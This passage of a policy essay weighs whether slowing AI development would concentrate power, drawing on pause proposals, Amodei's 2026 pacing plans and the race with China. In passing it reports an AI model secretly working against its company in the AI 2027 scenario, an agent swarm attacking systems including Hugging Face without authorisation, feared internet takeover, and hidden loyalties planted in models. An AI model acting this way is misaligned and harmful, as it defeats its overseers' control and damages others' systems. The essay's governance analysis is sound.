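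The most worrying abuse would be for a government to halt AI development at its own companies and continue it in secret. The government would know where the chips were, and no domestic rival could match what it built. Scher's group lists covert state projects among the main threats to the agreement. However, the United States and China would verify each other's compliance, so a president planning a coup would have to hide the project from Chinese inspectors as well as from Congress. A national pause would not have this check, so someone worried about coups should be much warier of it than of an international pause.

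Ending the halt could also be dangerous. The group suggests that one condition for lifting restrictions might be a globally monitored AI project. Such a project would have many of the problems that Forethought sees in a single national project, though more countries would be watching it. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong* opposes centralising development in one organisation because this would create a single point of failure, vulnerable to "human greed and stupidity". It proposes that countries agree to pause before deciding on any joint project.

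### A slowdown that leaves a committee in charge

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and co-authors, describes a slowdown that prevents an AI takeover but leaves power concentrated. OpenBrain, a leading American company, finds evidence that its best model is working against it. In one ending, the company continues without slowing down, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, an oversight committee of company executives and government officials votes to slow down. OpenBrain restricts communication between copies of the model, brings in outside researchers, and shuts the model down when they confirm it is misaligned. It then builds safer successors whose reasoning people can read.

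The government gives OpenBrain the other American companies' compute so that the US keeps its lead over China during the slowdown. OpenBrain then builds a superintelligence that obeys its instructions, and the small committee controls it.

AI 2027 presents its slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from a starting point where power was already concentrated. It states that the ending is not a recommendation and makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. The scenario is fiction, but the connection it draws between slowing and centralising is plausible. In the ending, a committee has exclusive access to the best AI, its country depends on a single supplier, and the public has to hope that the members restrain one another. A slowdown that kept several companies at the same level would avoid this concentration of power, but would be harder to arrange during a race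 with another state.

### What happens when a pause ends

A pause could also make later progress more sudden. If chips keep improving while nobody trains larger models, developers will be able to use years of improvements at once when the pause ends. People call this stored-up potential a hardware overhang. PauseAI illustrates it with the price-performance of graphics chips, which doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after 20. The risk of a coup would rise if one project got the new chips first and gained a large lead before rivals or regulators could react.

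PauseAI calls an overhang a serious concern, though it thinks there are strong arguments that one is unlikely. It would extend the pause to hardware research, and would not let development resume until people knew how to build safe AI. Governments could also raise the limit gradually, so that no project could jump far ahead in one step.

Historical evidence is weak either way. In the forum discussion *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, one participant looked at the total tonnage of many countries' navies from 1865 to 2011, a period that includes the treaties that limited warships between the world wars. The American navy seemed to show an overhang, and perhaps the Italian navy did too, but the other great powers' navies did not.

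Better algorithms could create a much larger overhang than better chips. If the threefold annual improvement continued during a pause, developers could do nearly 16 times as much with the same compute after two and a half years. PauseAI's hardware trend would take ten years to produce the same gain. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing, warns that a temporary ban on large training runs alone could end in "extraordinarily fast progress" and a more intense international race. PauseAI also supports restricting algorithmic research, but acknowledges that software is harder to trace than hardware. Governments must therefore choose between a pause that is fairly easy to police but risks a sudden jump at the end, and a more thorough one that requires monitoring researchers.

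## The case that slowing would concentrate power or hand it to rivals

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, argue that a slowdown would keep today's leading companies and countries ahead, and many advocates of open-source AI agree. They think the best check on a would-be ruler is for everyone else to have AI too. Other critics of slowing worry more about rival countries, and expect authoritarian states to keep developing AI while democracies hold back.

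### From Andreessen to the slowdown call of 2026

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the accelerationist case in 2023. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and that markets prevent monopolies and cartels. A few months earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, he had written that he expected large AI companies to form a cartel by exploiting exaggerated fears to win rules that shut out their competitors. He wanted big companies and start-ups to be allowed to build AI as fast as they could, and open-source AI to spread freely.

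Andreessen was mostly writing about markets, but his argument also applies to coups. A plotter needs better AI than the people who might stop him. If courts, opposition parties, journalists and rival companies have AI about as good as his, they can secure their networks against his hackers and work out what he is planning. If only three companies can get a licence to build strong models, all these groups depend on those three companies for access to them.

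Opponents of a slowdown have had a new proposal to answer since 12 September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to slow down. Anthropic had been moving in this direction for months. In June it wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, Amodei joined more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies in asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026).

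Amodei gave two reasons for going further. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

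By pacing, Amodei does not mean that companies should stop training models. He wants them to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its training process as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
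2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed that a slower pace was needed, according to Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. OpenAI also committed to admitting evaluators. But ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, had dissented two days before the essay appeared, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*.

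### Does the plan address power grabs?

Amodei starts the September essay by listing the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. The list does not include a seizure of power, although he had discussed one at length three months earlier in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. There he warned that AI's rapid progress creates the conditions for a "surprise seizure of power". He worried about drone armies that obey unlawful orders and about AI that infers the private details of every citizen's life. He also thought companies could capture a state, as the East India Company once took on the powers of a government.

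Amodei's remedies in June were safeguards, and several resemble Forethought's. Courts or a legal review panel could hold an off switch for autonomous weapons, and governments could never use them at home. Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. Amodei thinks neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI, and that both need checks on their power.

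Amodei takes the danger of coups seriously but does not offer it as a reason to slow down. Some of his pacing measures would still help guard against coups. Evaluators with access to the training process could more easily find a secret loyalty in a model, and they would know about powerful models that the company keeps for internal use.

Amodei's later proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, bears even more directly on coups. It includes a "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to research more capable models. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

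A wait like this would make it harder for an intelligence explosion to widen a small lead. Suppose one company is three months ahead. If it had to wait 90 days before using its new model for research, its closest rival would have a similar model by then. A 14-day wait would offset only about a sixth of the lead. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the pledge hopelessly inadequate. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85, and he wants development to stop.

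### Would pacing freeze the leaders in place?

Many critics doubted the frontier AI companies' motives. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reported the view that a slowdown could consolidate these companies' power just as many others are trying to catch up. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argued that Anthropic needs the industry to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating.

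People who want more regulation have voiced some of the same suspicion. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Competitors who agree to limit what they build may be breaking antitrust law, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. These critics share Andreessen's fear of a cartel but would not accept his remedy of letting everyone build as fast as possible.

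A company can have a selfish reason to support a good policy, so its motive is weak evidence against the policy. The effect of limits depends on who has to follow them. For example, a leader might be six months ahead of a follower that would normally progress at the same speed.

| Limit | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|
| Both companies go at half speed | The follower needs a year, instead of six months, to reach the leader's present level, and the leader will have moved on by then |
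| Only the leader goes at half speed | The follower draws level after a year |
| The leader stops at a capability threshold | The follower draws level after six months |

The critics are right about the limit in the top row, which would preserve the leader's advantage and give the leader more time to use it. The other limits would reduce both the advantage and the time to use it. Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute, as Parekh reported in a second post, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. A company that reached a threshold could not train a more capable model until its safety measures were good enough, while companies below the threshold could keep going.

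Stopping at a threshold would help smaller companies catch up, if they could afford the safety measures once they reached it. If they couldn't, the cartel Andreessen warns about would form at the threshold instead. A threshold also wouldn't make any company share its models. Anthropic and OpenAI could stop at the same level and still keep their best systems from everyone else, so insiders would have exclusive access for longer.

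### Who should hold the brake?

In September, Amodei left much of the pacing to companies, with governments helping them to coordinate. By November he wanted a government agency, or third parties it licensed, to test frontier models, and the government to be able to block a training run inside a company. Parekh describes the result as close to a licence to train. OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day, proposing shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that they named no government role or means of enforcement.

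Industry self-regulation and government regulation would each make a different kind of coup easier. If companies police themselves, only friendly competitors would be checking on an executive with a secret project. A government agency could expose the executive, but a president who controlled the agency could approve companies that built obedient systems and hold back those that refused. The US government already has considerable power over the industry. In June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, as Parekh recounted in September. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, which is sensible, but a president willing to ignore courts could ignore that process too.

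The political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes that a citizens' assembly set the pace of AI development. Organisers would choose ordinary people by lottery, so neither a president nor an AI company could fill the assembly with allies. It could also weigh considerations that engineers and officials have reasons to neglect, including the danger of coups. But the members would depend on experts and companies to tell them what the models can do. Somebody else would also have to enforce their decision, and that person might be planning a coup. An assembly therefore looks more useful for deciding when to slow down or resume than for catching someone who cheats.

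Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, tried to design a pause that nobody could apply selectively. He favours decentralised technology and would rather start by making people legally liable for harm. But in *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested a "soft pause" in case liability was not enough, which would cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical time. Industrial AI chips would need new signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running, and the signatures would work for all the chips or none of them.

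Under this design, no official could switch off a rival's data centre while leaving a favourite's running. The design would not stop a government that had secretly built chips without the lock, and every major manufacturer would still have to agree to install it. But Buterin's support for such a measure shows that someone can want power over AI to be widely spread and still accept a temporary limit on everyone.

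### Would open models be a better check?

Advocates of open-source AI would rather make strong models so widely available that nobody needs to decide who gets them. Once a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, no president or executive can cut off other people's access. Outside researchers can also look for hidden loyalties in the model without asking permission, although publishing the parameters doesn't reveal how the developer trained it.

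Publishing a model's weights does not give everyone the same amount of compute to run it, however. If a government can run a million copies and a civil liberties group can run a hundred, the government still has ten thousand times as many AI workers. The group is better off than it would be with no AI, because a hundred capable assistants could read many official documents. But they could not match a surveillance system that watches the entire population, and they would be little use against an army of robots.

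Publishing a model also releases all of its capabilities together, including the weapons design that Forethought wants to restrict to a few people. A company that runs the model itself can refuse requests for weapons designs, but it loses that control once it publishes the parameters. Open models are therefore a good way to spread capabilities that are safe for everyone to have, but they become less suitable as general models get better at designing weapons.

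Openness also conflicts with the argument about foreign rivals. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so anyone who relies on them as a check on American companies is relying on developers in an authoritarian state. That state might have planted loyalties to itself in the models.

### If democracies slow down and China does not

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give whichever country had it a decisive military advantage. He also argued that a dictator with superintelligence might never lose power, because robots could police the population and would not rebel. He therefore wanted democracies to keep a clear lead over China and use part of it to deal with safety problems. A lead of a year or two would give them time to do this, while a lead of two months would leave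 them almost none.

Amodei similarly argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that if democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to convince them to stop. The economic rewards also make restraint harder. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted his description of AI as a "glittering prize" on which civilisation finds it very difficult to impose any limits. In his June essay, he compared a country with powerful AI, facing one three years behind, to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen.

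By September, Amodei had changed his mind about how urgently companies needed to slow down, but not about China. Both of his reasons for slowing concerned loss of control, and he promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the American lead. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reported that he told CBS News that month he had "a hawkish position on China". His January essay had already suggested denying chips to autocracies and using the resulting lead to develop AI more carefully, and in September he wanted to start using that lead.

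Some critics thought even this went too far. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who had insisted that week that winning the race was important. Whether Leavy is right depends on how large the lead is and how much of it the plan would use up.

### How large is the American lead?

In his June essay, Amodei wrote that US export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment were a major contributor to the American lead in AI. He wanted the United States and its allies to tighten those controls together. The controls also serve Anthropic's commercial interests by holding back its Chinese competitors.

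Even with the controls, the American lead in models is not large. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* that Moonshot, the Chinese company that released Kimi K3 in July, was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American models on the market. The true gap is probably wider, because Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models that they have not released, but a Chinese spy who stole one of those models could close the gap in a day.

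A lead of this size is more than enough for what Anthropic has promised, since a delay of fourteen days, or even six weeks, would not let China take the lead. But Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, and a lead of some months is too short for that. To slow down for a year or two and stay ahead, the United States would need chip controls that slow China considerably, or an agreement under which China slows down as well. The race argument is therefore a weak objection to modest pacing but a strong one to a long pause by democracies alone.

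An agreement has support outside the movement for a pause. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss it at their September talks on AI, starting with a shared definition of urgent safety concerns. Neither government took up Amodei's proposal when he made it, according to Parekh. The two ways of gaining time, an agreement and chip restrictions, may also conflict, since China has less reason to trust a partner that is trying to cut off its chips.

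### What a race could do at home

Some people who reject a unilateral pause still think the race argument leaves too much unproven. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, given that manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter, and how China would react if it saw the United States gaining an overwhelming lead. He also asks why Americans should assume they would still control AI powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant.

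Which Americans would control the AI matters more for the risk of a coup. Aschenbrenner expected the race to end with the US government running a single national project by 2027 or 2028, the kind of centralisation that Forethought advises against. Racing also gives generals a reason to deploy autonomous weapons before anyone has checked whom the weapons obey, and it gives a president a reason to call objections unpatriotic. A country could win the race with China by building an army obedient enough to carry out a coup at home.

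In his June essay, Amodei wants democracies to produce enough AI-powered drones and classified compute to defend one another, and courts and legislators to be able to restrain the weapons. These aims are compatible if the restraints come first, but in a race the drones are likely to come first, because a general can order them, while the restraints need a vote in Congress.

A larger lead over China would also make an American coup more dangerous. If other countries were only a few months behind, they might be able to resist a new ruler in Washington or support the opposition. If they were three years behind, they would be as outmatched as the medieval swordsmen in Amodei's comparison. Davidson's estimate of the risk of an American coup may be too high, but even a much smaller risk counts against making the American lead as large as possible.

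Amodei answers that a coalition of democracies should hold the lead, sharing chips freely among themselves and rejecting AI-powered repression. That would be safer than one country holding the lead, because a ruler who seized power in Washington would face allied countries with advanced AI of their own. American companies now own all the strongest models, so those allies would need access to the models, or projects able to build comparable ones, as well as the chips.
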